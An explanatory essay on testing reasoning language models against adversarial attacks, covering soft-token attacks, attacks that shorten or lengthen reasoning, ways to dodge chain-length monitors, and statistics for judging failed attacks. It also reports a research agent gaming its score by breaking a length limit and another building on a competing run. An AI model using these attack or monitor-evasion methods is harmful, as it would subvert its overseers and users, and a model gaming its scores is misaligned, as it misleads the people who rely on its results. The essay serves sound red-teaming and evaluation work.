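Let x be the full input, including the attacker's text, and let c be a reasoning chain. The probability that the attacker gets the target result is

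P(target | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(target | x, c), summed over all possible chains c

P(c | x) is the probability that the model writes chain c, and P(target | x, c) is the probability that the attack succeeds after that chain. An attacker can increase the sum by making chains that help the attack more likely, or by making the target more likely after chains the model would have written anyway.

An attacker can't check every possible chain of reasoning. Recording one chain and searching for the input that works best with it is easier, but it can pick the worse of two inputs, as in this invented example.

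| | Success after the recorded chain (probability 0.1) | Success after any other chain (probability 0.9) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 100% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Input B | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Input A always succeeds when the model writes the recorded chain, but the model does so only 10% of the time. With other chains, A succeeds 5% of the time, so its overall success rate is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5%. A tester who takes the shortcut will choose A, report a low attack success rate and conclude that reasoning makes the model robust, even though B would have succeeded 40% of the time.

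A higher value of the one-chain objective doesn't always mean a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues call such objectives inconsistent in their work on image attacks. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that aiming for one fixed response can also make a model look far more robust than it is.

The remedy is to run the model several times on each candidate input and average the results, much as EOT averages over an image defense's random choices. Even with 20 runs per input, the difference between A and B is only about two standard errors. If each chain has 16,000 tokens, those runs take 320,000 tokens per candidate, and a search may have to compare thousands of candidates. An attacker with a fixed amount of compute can therefore try fewer inputs as the chains get longer. This is a practical benefit of long reasoning,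 but it depends on how much compute the attacker has, so a tester should also report results with compute that grows with the length of the chain.

The final measurement also needs repeated runs. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that judging an attack by a single response overestimates robustness and can change which model appears safest.

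### OpenAI's soft-token test

The white-box attack by Zaremba and colleagues shows how hard it is to choose the right objective. A language model converts every token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The attack replaced words with *soft tokens*, which are embeddings that the attacker sets directly and that don't have to match any real word. Because their values can change by tiny amounts, the attacker can use gradient descent, as in attacks on images. Ordinary users can't send soft tokens to a model, so the test gives the attacker unrealistic power.

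The attack on the math tasks had four steps:

1. Split the problems into a training set and a test set.
2. Run the model on the training problems with varying amounts of reasoning, and record the chains.
3. Adjust the soft tokens to make the model more likely to write each recorded chain followed by the attacker's answer.
4. Insert the soft tokens into the test problems, let the model write new chains, and count how often it gives the attacker's answer.

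Using many chains avoids the crudest version of the one-chain mistake, and step 4 measures success on fresh chains. But the objective in step 3 still differs from the sum. It targets the model's usual reasoning followed by a wrong answer, so the attack doesn't search for inputs that corrupt the reasoning itself, which might be easier to find.

Step 3 also maximizes the *logarithm* of the probability, which heavily penalizes an input that almost never works after some of the chains. Suppose one input succeeds 90% of the time after half of the chains and 0.01% of the time after the rest, while input B succeeds 40% of the time after every chain. The first input has a higher overall success rate (45%), but its average logarithm is much lower (−4.7 against −0.9), so the training would favor B.

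Despite these flaws, the attack nearly always worked when the numbers had no size limit. The soft tokens then grew to more than 1,000 times the normal size of an embedding. In one example, the model solved a factoring problem correctly, noted that it should ignore the marked text, repeated the right answer, 259, and then answered 42. Nothing in the chain looked wrong, so a person or program checking only the reasoning would have missed the attack.

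The evidence that reasoning helps comes from the size-limited version of the attack, which repeatedly shrank the soft tokens to the average size of a normal embedding. The model did worst when the task was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. Attacks with enough soft tokens remained quite effective at the compute levels tested.

Zaremba and colleagues were less confident in this version, because the size limit makes the optimization harder and a stronger attack may exist. They also found the training somewhat unstable. In their sample chain, the model reread the prompt several times instead of reproducing its usual reasoning, reported different marked text each time, and eventually gave the correct answer. This suggests a more specific problem, which is that the attack had changed P(c | x) in the sum, so the model was no longer writing the chains that the soft tokens were trained on.

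A better attack would record new chains every few steps, with the current soft tokens in place, and continue training on those. Without testing that attack, the failures of the size-limited attack are weak evidence that the reasoning itself stopped it.

### Attacks on the amount of reasoning

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker may benefit from making the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues tested this with a "Think Less" attack, which used text found by their human red-teamers. It worked better than their ordinary static attack, especially on o1-mini. It also shortened o1-mini's reasoning much more than o1-preview's.

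This fits the idea that reasoning had been protecting o1-mini, but the added text may have been more persuasive for some other reason. A tester could check this by keeping the text and forcing the model to reason for its usual length. If the attack still worked just as well, shorter reasoning would not be the cause.

An attacker who can shorten a model's reasoning can partly undo a developer's choice of a high reasoning setting. The researchers therefore checked whether their other attacks had worked by shortening the reasoning. Most hardly changed the amount of reasoning, and a few, including the size-limited soft tokens, sometimes increased it.

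Attacks usually succeeded more often in the runs with the most reasoning, so very long reasoning can also be a bad sign. Zaremba and colleagues describe these long chains as unproductive loops and suggest that an attacker could cause them on purpose, which they call "nerd sniping." Their automated attacker sometimes found such a distraction, but they didn't test it as a separate attack, and confusing inputs may cause both the long reasoning and the successful attacks. A tester could check whether the extra length does harm by adding a distraction to a random half of the inputs and comparing how often the same attack succeeds on each half.

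Other researchers have shown that outsiders can deliberately lengthen a model's reasoning, often to waste computing power. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes an attack through web content that increased a model's reasoning by up to 46 times while its answers stayed correct. This attack would count as a failure by the usual measure, which is whether the answers are wrong, but *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies induced overthinking as an exploitable vulnerability because someone has to pay for the extra computation. A test should therefore record the cost of each answer as well as whether it is right.

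#### Monitoring the length of the chain

Zaremba and colleagues point out that the developer can see how much a model reasons, and suggest a monitor that flags unusually short reasoning. The monitor could also flag unusually long reasoning. What counts as unusual depends on the task, since adding two numbers needs less reasoning than a competition problem.

False alarms could outnumber real attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the monitor flags 90% of attacks and 1% of ordinary requests. Fewer than one in 100 flagged requests would be a real attack. Blocking every flagged request would mostly affect innocent users, so it may be better to rerun them with a fixed amount of reasoning.

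Length alone also doesn't distinguish careful reasoning from repetition. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) proposes a detector designed to stop excessive or repetitive reasoning while preserving useful reflection. The detector is based on attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of its text. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks each reasoning step as the model writes it, so that it can intervene before a bad step affects the answer.

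The attacker in the test has to know about the monitor, just as attackers had to know about the detectors for altered images. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a monitor for models that control robots, which checks whether a model's written plan matches its actions. At a setting that flagged 10% of ordinary runs, the monitor caught every attack that swapped one named thing for another in the text, but only 6.7% of attacks designed to avoid detection. An attacker could try to evade a length monitor by shortening the chain to just above the threshold. The tester would then have to measure whether that is short enough to help the attack.

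### A defense tested with an attacker trained for each target

Developers can also train a model to resist an attack before it starts reasoning. In May 2026, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* tested this approach on five open reasoning models. The training uses pairs of prompts, one clean and one that contains an attack. It relies on activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it reads. A frozen copy of the original model, with activations h₀, reads the clean prompt. A second copy, with weights θ and activations h_θ, reads the attacked prompt and learns to match:

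minimize over θ: Σ ‖ h_θ(attacked) − h₀(clean) ‖²

The sum covers every layer of the network and the last few tokens before the model's response, usually about six, which are the same in both prompts. A similar term for harmless prompts helps preserve the model's normal behavior. The training doesn't need to process the reasoning chains, whereas the rival method in the study, output consistency training, teaches the model to reproduce its entire original response to the clean prompt, including the reasoning chain.

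The attacker trained for each defended model was a small language model, and for prompt injection it made about 19,200 attempts during training. In this table, the static columns give the share of fixed-attack attempts that succeeded, and the adaptive columns give the share of test examples on which at least one of the trained attacker's eight attempts succeeded.

| Model | Activation training, static | Activation training, adaptive | Output training, static | Output training, adaptive |
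|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 63.0% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 59.3% | 2.5% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 49.5% | 17.8% | 42–43% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 37.0% | 27.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 96–100% | 3.1% | 98–100% |

The ranges reflect small differences between two sets of figures in the paper. Without either defense, the adaptive attackers succeeded on 91% to 100% of examples.

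On three of the models, static tests made both defenses look nearly perfect, but adaptive attackers still succeeded on most examples. The attackers had eight tries per example, which explains little of the difference. If each try against Qwen3-8B with activation training had an independent 0.7% chance of success, eight tries would succeed on only about 5% of examples, but the adaptive attackers succeeded on 59%.

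The result for GPT-OSS-20B with activation training is suspicious. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 37.0% of examples in eight tries, while the fixed attacks worked 39.3% of the time in a single try. An attacker trained against the model should do better than fixed attacks, so 37.0% probably understates the model's vulnerability. The attacker may have trained too briefly, because the researchers chose the training length using undefended models, and defended ones may take longer to break. They also didn't test gradient-based white-box attacks.

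Activation training protected better against jailbreaks than output training. Against activation training, adaptive attackers with 40 attempts per request succeeded on 0% to 14% of requests for four of the models and 33% for Gemma. They succeeded on 1% to 57% of requests against output training and 88% to 100% with no defense.

Both defenses can make models less useful. Activation training against jailbreaks lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 3 to 8 percentage points. Output training against prompt injection reduced Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy on one set of ordinary tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%, so its better score in the table may partly reflect a broken model.

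Another experiment targeted the reasoning directly by replacing each defended model's chain of thought with one from the undefended model that contained a decision to comply with a jailbreak. The defended model then wrote the answer. Models with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those with output training tended to comply. Activation training therefore seems to determine the refusal before the reasoning starts, so an attacker would gain little by corrupting the chain.

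The study didn't vary the length of the reasoning, so it doesn't show whether longer chains help. A tester could use the same swap on any open reasoning model that resists attacks. If the model still refuses when given a chain that argues for compliance, its resistance probably doesn't come from the reasoning.

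## Choosing who or what searches for attacks

A good objective lets testers tell which of two attacks is stronger, but someone or something still has to find strong attacks. The fourth step of a test is to choose who or what will search for them and decide how many resources the search may use.

### Four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses for language models in an October 2025 study, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2026. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

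Every search followed the same loop: propose attacks, score them, keep the most promising ones and use those to propose more.

| Searcher | How it proposes the next attack | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap | 500 steps of 512 queries in the original method |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model writes attacks, and training rewards it for the ones that score well | 32 sessions of five tries per task |
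| Evolutionary search | A language model rewrites promising earlier attempts | Up to 800 queries per task |
| People | Participants in a public contest revise their own attempts | More than 500 people, $20,000 in prizes |

Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they expected to work best on each defense, so the study doesn't rank the four methods. They used gradient search on only one defense and think it is still unreliable for text. In the evolutionary search, a second language model rated each attempt from 1 to 10 to guide the next ones.

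None of the 12 defenses relied on reasoning. Three changed the prompt, three retrained the model to resist attacks, four added a filter, and two depended on information hidden from the attacker. The 90% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often attacks would succeed against a model that reasons for longer. But the study shows that weak attacks can have success rates near zero against very different defenses, so a similar result for a reasoning model would be weak evidence of robustness.

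The 12 defenses are also not a representative sample. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses in which an agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the attacks in their tests could not succeed against that design.

Some of the *targets* were reasoning models, however, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, which the researchers tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks with prompt injections. With no added defense, the benchmark's static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, while evolutionary search succeeded on 75% of tasks. The model was still harder to attack than the other three, on which the search succeeded on 96% to 100% of tasks. The researchers didn't run the search at different reasoning levels, so it's unclear how much of GPT-5 Mini's advantage came from reasoning.

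### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared the contest with the evolutionary search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. For each combination, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69%.

This comparison favors the people, because it compares the combined efforts of up to several hundred participants with a single run of the search. Results varied a lot between runs, so more runs would have helped. If each run had an independent 69% chance on every combination, two runs would succeed on about 90%, though the failures probably cluster on the harder combinations. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

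The contest also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on and off. Each row below covers one task, with and without one of the defenses, and each figure is the share of submissions that succeeded.

| Defense in the test | No defense, thinking off | No defense, thinking on | With defense, thinking off | With defense, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON (compares two runs) | 2.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
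| PromptGuard (filter) | 9.3% | 4.7% | 23.8% | 7.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 4.4% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28.8% | 10.7% | 43.7% | 21.4% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 2.9% | 12.8% | 4.8% | 32.5% |

With thinking on, attacks succeeded more often in three of the five tasks and less often in the other two, with or without the defense. But the figures are too unreliable to show much about reasoning. With thinking off, adding the PromptGuard filter appears to raise the success rate from 9.3% to 23.8%, even though the filter only blocks text and so can hardly make attacks easier.

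The prizes may explain part of this. Shorter attacks earned more, so participants who had found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of it, which raises the share of successful submissions. A contest to test the effect of reasoning should randomly assign participants to different levels of model reasoning and count each person's attempts up to the first success. OpenAI's test with 40 red-teamers came close to this design.

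### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated." For each of the 13 defenses they broke, they read the paper and the code, guessed why the defense might fail, built an attack based on that guess and revised it after each failure. Yet they needed no new techniques, which suggests that a program might find many of these attacks by combining known ones.

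*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that searches for the combination of parts from earlier adaptive attacks that works best against a given defense. On ten of 24 defenses, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the standard automated test, and it did about as well or better on the rest. But the paper describes inventing truly new attacks as out of reach for automation.

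#### Agents that attack image defenses

Language models make more flexible automation possible, since an agent can read a defense's code and write its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini and colleagues, measures how well agents do this. It contains 51 defenses in their original research code and 24 from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyze. The agent has to alter 1,000 images, and a defense counts as broken if its accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

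In the final version of the benchmark, from 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the textbook defenses but only 37% of the real ones. The best-performing agent in the first version shows where the difficulty lay. Of the 51 real defenses,

- it got 31 running in a usable form,
- it could compute gradients through 22,
- a one-step attack worked on 13,
- and a full attack worked on 11.

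Most of the failures happened before the attack began. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Even giving an agent the published paper that showed how to break a defense hardly helped.

These failures come more from poor software engineering than from a lack of insight into defenses, and agents have since become much better programmers. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, although the two did about equally well on the textbook ones. The 37% is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now. Attacks were also cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defense.

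#### Agents that improve the search itself

*Claudini* (2026) reports that attack algorithms devised by agents outperformed more than 30 existing ones against language models, including a safety classifier that reasons before it decides. It argues that a defense must at least withstand such agents before anyone can credibly claim it is robust.

This conflicts with the 2020 position less than it seems, because Tramèr and colleagues objected to applying the same attack to every defense, while a research agent revises its attack after seeing the results. The agents in *Claudini* made most of their progress by combining and tuning existing methods, and known methods had also been enough to break the 13 defenses in 2020.

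But the researchers still made one of the hardest choices, which was what loss the agents should minimize. In several of the 2020 cases, the mistake was in the choice of loss. For a reasoning model, an objective built around a single recorded chain can favor the weaker of two attacks. An agent that optimizes such an objective well will still produce a weak attack, so a person should check the objective, or the agent should be free to change it.

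The experiments also show how to set up a research agent:

- **Give it the existing attacks.** With a library of earlier methods, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 (lower is better). Starting from one method and with access to the internet, it reached only 2.12.
- **Test its attacks on tasks it has not seen.** Once one agent ran out of real improvements, it began to game the score, for instance by exceeding the limit on the attack's length. Its reported results improved, but the attacks did not work better on new targets.
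- **Keep separate runs apart.** Another agent found a competing run on the same computers and started building on its solutions.

*Claudini* calls its results a lower bound on what research agents can do. The results also depend on white-box access, which a developer has for its own model but an outside tester usually doesn't.

### How many tries to allow

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, measured how much more often attacks succeed when the attacker gets more tries. It used three models as both attackers and targets, in 21 scenarios such as reviewing code or drafting replies to customers. The attacker had up to 15 tries and could see all its earlier attempts and the target's answers, while the target started afresh each time. The table shows, for each target, the share of 315 runs in which the attacker had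 succeeded by a given try.

| Target | 1 try | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

All three models would have looked nearly perfect in a test with only one try. The rates were still rising after 15 tries, so the last column does not show their maximum.

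Extra tries help partly because each is a chance to get lucky. To separate luck from learning, Jain and colleagues reran some scenarios with an attacker that could not see its earlier attempts or the answers to them. It succeeded in none of 36 runs, compared with 13 of 36 for the attacker that could. The experiment covers only three scenarios, and two of the 13 successes are debatable, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Sending the same model 15 unrelated attacks is therefore a much weaker test than using an attacker that learns from each failure.

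Some recent evaluations still allow very few tries. *APEX* (October 2026), a defense for agents, was tested with attacks tuned separately to each defense it was compared with. This is good practice, but the attacker had only four or five tries per case. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, a limit of five tries would have missed more than half of the successes found within 15 tries.

In the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues, a single run of the evolutionary search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. They suspect that parallel searches would use the remaining queries better. By contrast, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that people's successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to their attempts in the public contest on 13 models. The contest had 464 participants and 8,648 successful attacks, but most of the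 models ran with thinking disabled, so we can learn little about reasoning from it.

#### Rehearsals and feedback

The tester should set separate limits on the attacker's tries against the victim and on practice tries. The example claim about an email assistant allowed 50 tries per inbox. An attacker who can open an account with the same assistant can practice on their own inboxes as often as their resources allow, then send the victim only the best result.

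The feedback available to the search also needs a limit. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection defenses, notes that the search by Nasr and colleagues could use a defense's internal scores as well as the agent's reasoning and tool calls. It argues that their results therefore show which defenses can be broken in principle, but not how well those defenses would hold up against an ordinary attacker. Both are worth knowing, so the tester of a reasoning model can run the search once with access to the chain of thought and once without. Comparing the two runs also shows how much protection depends on keeping the chain hidden.

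### Choosing a mix

The choice of attacker can matter as much as the choice of target. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, the attacker Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16.8% of its runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. Yet in a scenario about a shopkeeper in a game, GPT-5.4 succeeded in eight of 15 runs and Opus in none. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, although they had three times as many runs.

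Repeating a search with the same attacker can also help. In a later experiment on the game scenario, Opus won ten of 45 runs. A sensible automated test therefore uses at least two different attacker models and several runs of each, and counts a task as broken if any run succeeds. Every reasoning level needs its own search with the same mix of attackers and the same budget. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, the attacks worked again 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% on a different one.

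Automated searches are fairly cheap. Suppose the email assistant has 100 test inboxes, each search may use 800 queries per inbox, and tokens cost $10 per million. One search costs about $12,800 at the long setting, with 16,000 reasoning tokens per query, and about $800 at the short setting, with 1,000. Running the attacker model adds to both costs. A tester on a small budget could first run a search with fewer queries on every inbox, then spend the remaining money on longer searches of the inboxes where the first attack failed. The rule for moving on to a longer search has to be the same at both reasoning settings, or the comparison is unfair.

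People are most useful where automated searches fail. They can notice that an objective is wrong and try strategies that attacker models refuse to write. Professional testers have been slow to automate their work. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 red-teamers, 11 of whom had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them.

Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend some time attacking their own defense by hand, since they know it best. But most designers of the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested had tried and failed to break their own work, and outsiders then succeeded. An outside team has less reason to stop early, but it needs to know what it is attacking. Participants in the contest by Nasr and colleagues did not know which defenses were in place, or whether there were any, so they achieved their perfect collective score with less information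 than a proper adaptive test provides.

The prizes in the two public contests came to $20,000 and $40,000, not counting the cost of running the models and judging the results. A large developer can afford that. Most academic groups can't, but they can publish their code and make the defended model easy for others to query. The larger contest had support from AI developers and from the British and American government institutes that test AI. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models, and the institutes received the full set.

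If the developer uses those attacks to improve the model, the earlier result no longer applies, and the searchers have to start again on the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a test set in machine learning, which researchers should use only after they have finished making changes.

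## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

A low attack success rate may mean the model is robust, or only that the search was too weak. The last step of a test is to work out which explanation is correct and report the result in enough detail for others to check.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack on an image classifier failed because of obfuscated gradients rather than because the classifier is robust. None of them should occur if the attack is working properly. Only some of them apply to reasoning models.

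| Warning sign for images | Counterpart for a reasoning model | Still valid? |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | A fixed attack beats a search that could have started from it | Yes |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | A search over text beats a search using gradients | No, this is normal |
| Unlimited attacks fall short of 100% | The attack fails even when the attacker also writes the user's request | Only for prompt injection |
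| Random search succeeds where gradients fail | Repeating the plain request beats the search | Yes |
| A larger limit on changes does not help | More tries do not break more tasks | Partly, since some tasks may be unbreakable |

A search that could have submitted the fixed attack as its first try should do at least as well as that attack, just as an iterative attack on images should beat a one-step attack. Doing worse suggests that the search failed, as in the suspicious result for GPT-OSS-20B with activation training.

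A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and use any black-box method, so if a black-box attack beats a gradient attack on images, this suggests that the gradients are misleading. On text, gradient search is so unreliable that Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work on the words directly. If such an attack beats gradient search, this shows only that the gradient result is no evidence of robustness. A more useful check is to run the same text search with and without access to the reasoning chain. If the search does worse with access, something is wrong with it.

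If an attacker can change an image without limit, they can replace a cat with a dog, so any attack on a classifier should eventually succeed 100% of the time. This isn't guaranteed for a language model, which could in principle refuse every forbidden request. For prompt injection, the tester can create a case where the attack should succeed by letting the attacker write the user's request too. The request would then tell the email assistant to send the message to the attacker's address, and a working assistant should do so almost every time. If it doesn't, the low attack success rate may only mean that the email tool is broken. The soft-token attack by Zaremba and colleagues passed a similar check when it had no size limit, but this doesn't show that it worked well with a limit.

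For random search on images, Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. For a language model, the simplest random search is to send the same request repeatedly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues did this in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), using 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model. With no attack, 83% of the requests produced at least one answer in 50 that the grader counted as harmful, although many of the requests were not clearly harmful themselves. In an earlier study with a different grader, the best of 17 published jailbreaks scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. An attack that can't beat plain repetition with the same number of tries is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

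Adding attempts to a run can't reduce the number of tasks broken, though it can reduce the success rate per attempt. If the number of broken tasks stops rising, either the search is stuck or the remaining tasks are hard to break, and a fresh run with a different attacker may show which. This sign applies only to the attacker's budget, because more reasoning by the model can raise the attack success rate before lowering it, even if the attack is sound.

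Some failures can also be detected from an attack's own records. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) provides automatic checks for six of them. One check catches attacks that find an adversarial example, move past it and return a later image that doesn't fool the model. The versions of PGD in the four most widely used attack libraries all had this fault. Another checks whether the loss was still improving in the last ten steps. Someone testing a reasoning model can apply similar checks by grading every attempt instead of just the last one, and by treating a search as unfinished if its best score was still rising when the budget ran out. As Pintor and colleagues point out, a stronger attack may exist even if none of the checks finds a problem.

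### Positive controls

A positive control is a target that the tester knows to be weak. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the real target means little. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built such a control for image defenses:

1. Take an image and make many altered versions of it, some well inside the allowed limit and some exactly at the limit.
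2. Keep the defended network, but replace its last layer with one trained to tell these two groups apart.
3. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly. The images at the limit now get a different label from the original, so adversarial examples certainly exist.
4. Run the original attack on this network and see whether it finds one.

To pass this test, an attack had to succeed on at least 95% of images. The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defenses failed. One succeeded on only 4% of images because a coding error let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded on every image in the test, and the accuracy of the real defense fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

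Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because two flawed evaluations also passed. In one, the attack was sound, but the researchers had set it to avoid the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. The tester should therefore also run a random attack on the control.

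*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) applied the same idea to text. The researchers used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, a small early language model, produce a very unlikely word. They then tested whether two leading attacks of the time could find any input with the same effect. The attacks solved 11.1% and 3.1% of the cases, and only 30.6% and 9.5% with ten times as many tokens. The attacks' earlier failures against chatbots were therefore no evidence that the chatbots were robust.

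To check whether an attack can find weaknesses in a reasoning model, a tester can plant one and leave the model's long reasoning on. This is a better control than turning reasoning off or using an older model with known weaknesses, because an attack that works well on short answers may still fail on long chains of reasoning. For example, the tester could add an exception to the email assistant's standing instructions, such as permission to send summaries to the user's accountant, and tell the attacker everything else. The tester first confirms that a message using the exception works at every reasoning level, then measures how often the attacker's search finds it.

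Suppose the search finds the planted weakness in 90% of inboxes when reasoning is short but only 30% when it is long. If the success rate of attacks on the real assistant falls from 40% to 13%, the worse search could explain the whole decline, because both rates fell by about two thirds.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to weigh a failed search. Let w be the chance that the search succeeds against a weak model, and r the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably robust one. A failure multiplies the odds that the model is robust by

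(1 − r) / (1 − w)

If the search breaks 90% of weak models (w) and 10% of acceptable ones (r), one failed search multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9. If w is only 30%, the odds rise by a factor of 1.3. Even a powerful attack can be uninformative if it breaks most acceptable models too. With w at 90% and r at 85%, the factor is 1.5. The positive control gives an estimate of w, but Kaur notes that developers almost never publish one. The estimate will be too high if the real target detects the test and behaves more carefully as a result.

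### Reading success against budget

Carlini and colleagues advise testers of image defenses to plot the attack success rate against the size of the allowed change, and to extend the plot until the rate reaches 100%. For a reasoning model, the horizontal axis can show the number of tries or the attacker's compute, with one curve for each reasoning level. The invented figures below show the share of tasks broken within a given number of tries, with two possible outcomes for long reasoning.

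| Tries per task | 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 10% | 35% | 60% | 70% | 71% |
| Long reasoning, outcome A | 2% | 10% | 30% | 55% | 70% |
| Long reasoning, outcome B | 2% | 10% | 18% | 20% | 20% |

In outcome A, reasoning only delays the attacker, who breaks almost as many tasks in the end. In outcome B, reasoning seems to protect half of all tasks, if the positive control shows that the search was still working. The two outcomes would be indistinguishable in a test that stopped at ten tries. The delay in outcome A is still useful if the developer can detect or block an attacker before the 50th try.

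Zaremba and colleagues write that the attack success rate on the arithmetic tasks "tends to zero" as the model's compute grows, but this describes only the range they tested. They left some combinations of attacker effort and model compute blank in their plots because they had too few samples, and they say that these models are breakable.

Longer reasoning may not protect anyone even if the attack's success rate does tend to zero. Suppose the success rate per try halves whenever the model's compute doubles. Lowering it from 1% to 0.01% then takes 100 times as much compute, and the developer pays for the longer reasoning on every ordinary request. An attacker can cancel out each doubling by making twice as many independent tries. To support a broader claim, the tester would have to show that the success rate falls faster than an attacker can add tries, and check this again at higher levels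 of compute.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore can't rule out success rates up to about 1%. At a 1% rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. Ruling out a greater than 5% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would take about 5,840 attempts without a success. For harms so severe that one success in 100,000 attempts matters, Kaur calculates that a test would need almost 300,000 attempts without a success.

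A test in which no attack succeeds can still be strong evidence against common failures. If the true success rate is 1%, a test of 520 attempts, the size of one widely used set of harmful requests, would show at least one success 99.5% of the time. At a true rate of 0.1%, the same test would show no successes 59% of the time.

#### When attempts are not independent

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent. In an adaptive search, each try builds on the last, so Kaur counts the whole search as a single trial. If the 300 attempts on a task came from five searches of 60 tries each, the tester has five trials. Five failures are compatible with a search that succeeds up to 45% of the time. To get another independent trial, the tester has to start over with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over from earlier searches.

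Fixed attacks can also be related, for example when many of them use the same template. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 attempts are worth about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 3%.

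Tasks also differ in difficulty, so the average success rate per attempt doesn't determine what happens over many attempts. The average is 1% in each row below.

| How the risk is spread | Tasks broken after 100 tries |
|---|---|
| 1% per try on every task | 63% |
| 10% per try on a tenth of the tasks, none on the rest | 10% |
| Certain success on one task in 100, none on the rest | 1% |

Predicting the results of 1,000 tries from 100 is risky, and it is safer to run the additional tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially on any single task as tries are added, but that the average of this chance over many tasks can shrink much more slowly, following a power law. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the differences between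 tasks with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. The right curve is disputed, however, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow a clean power law.

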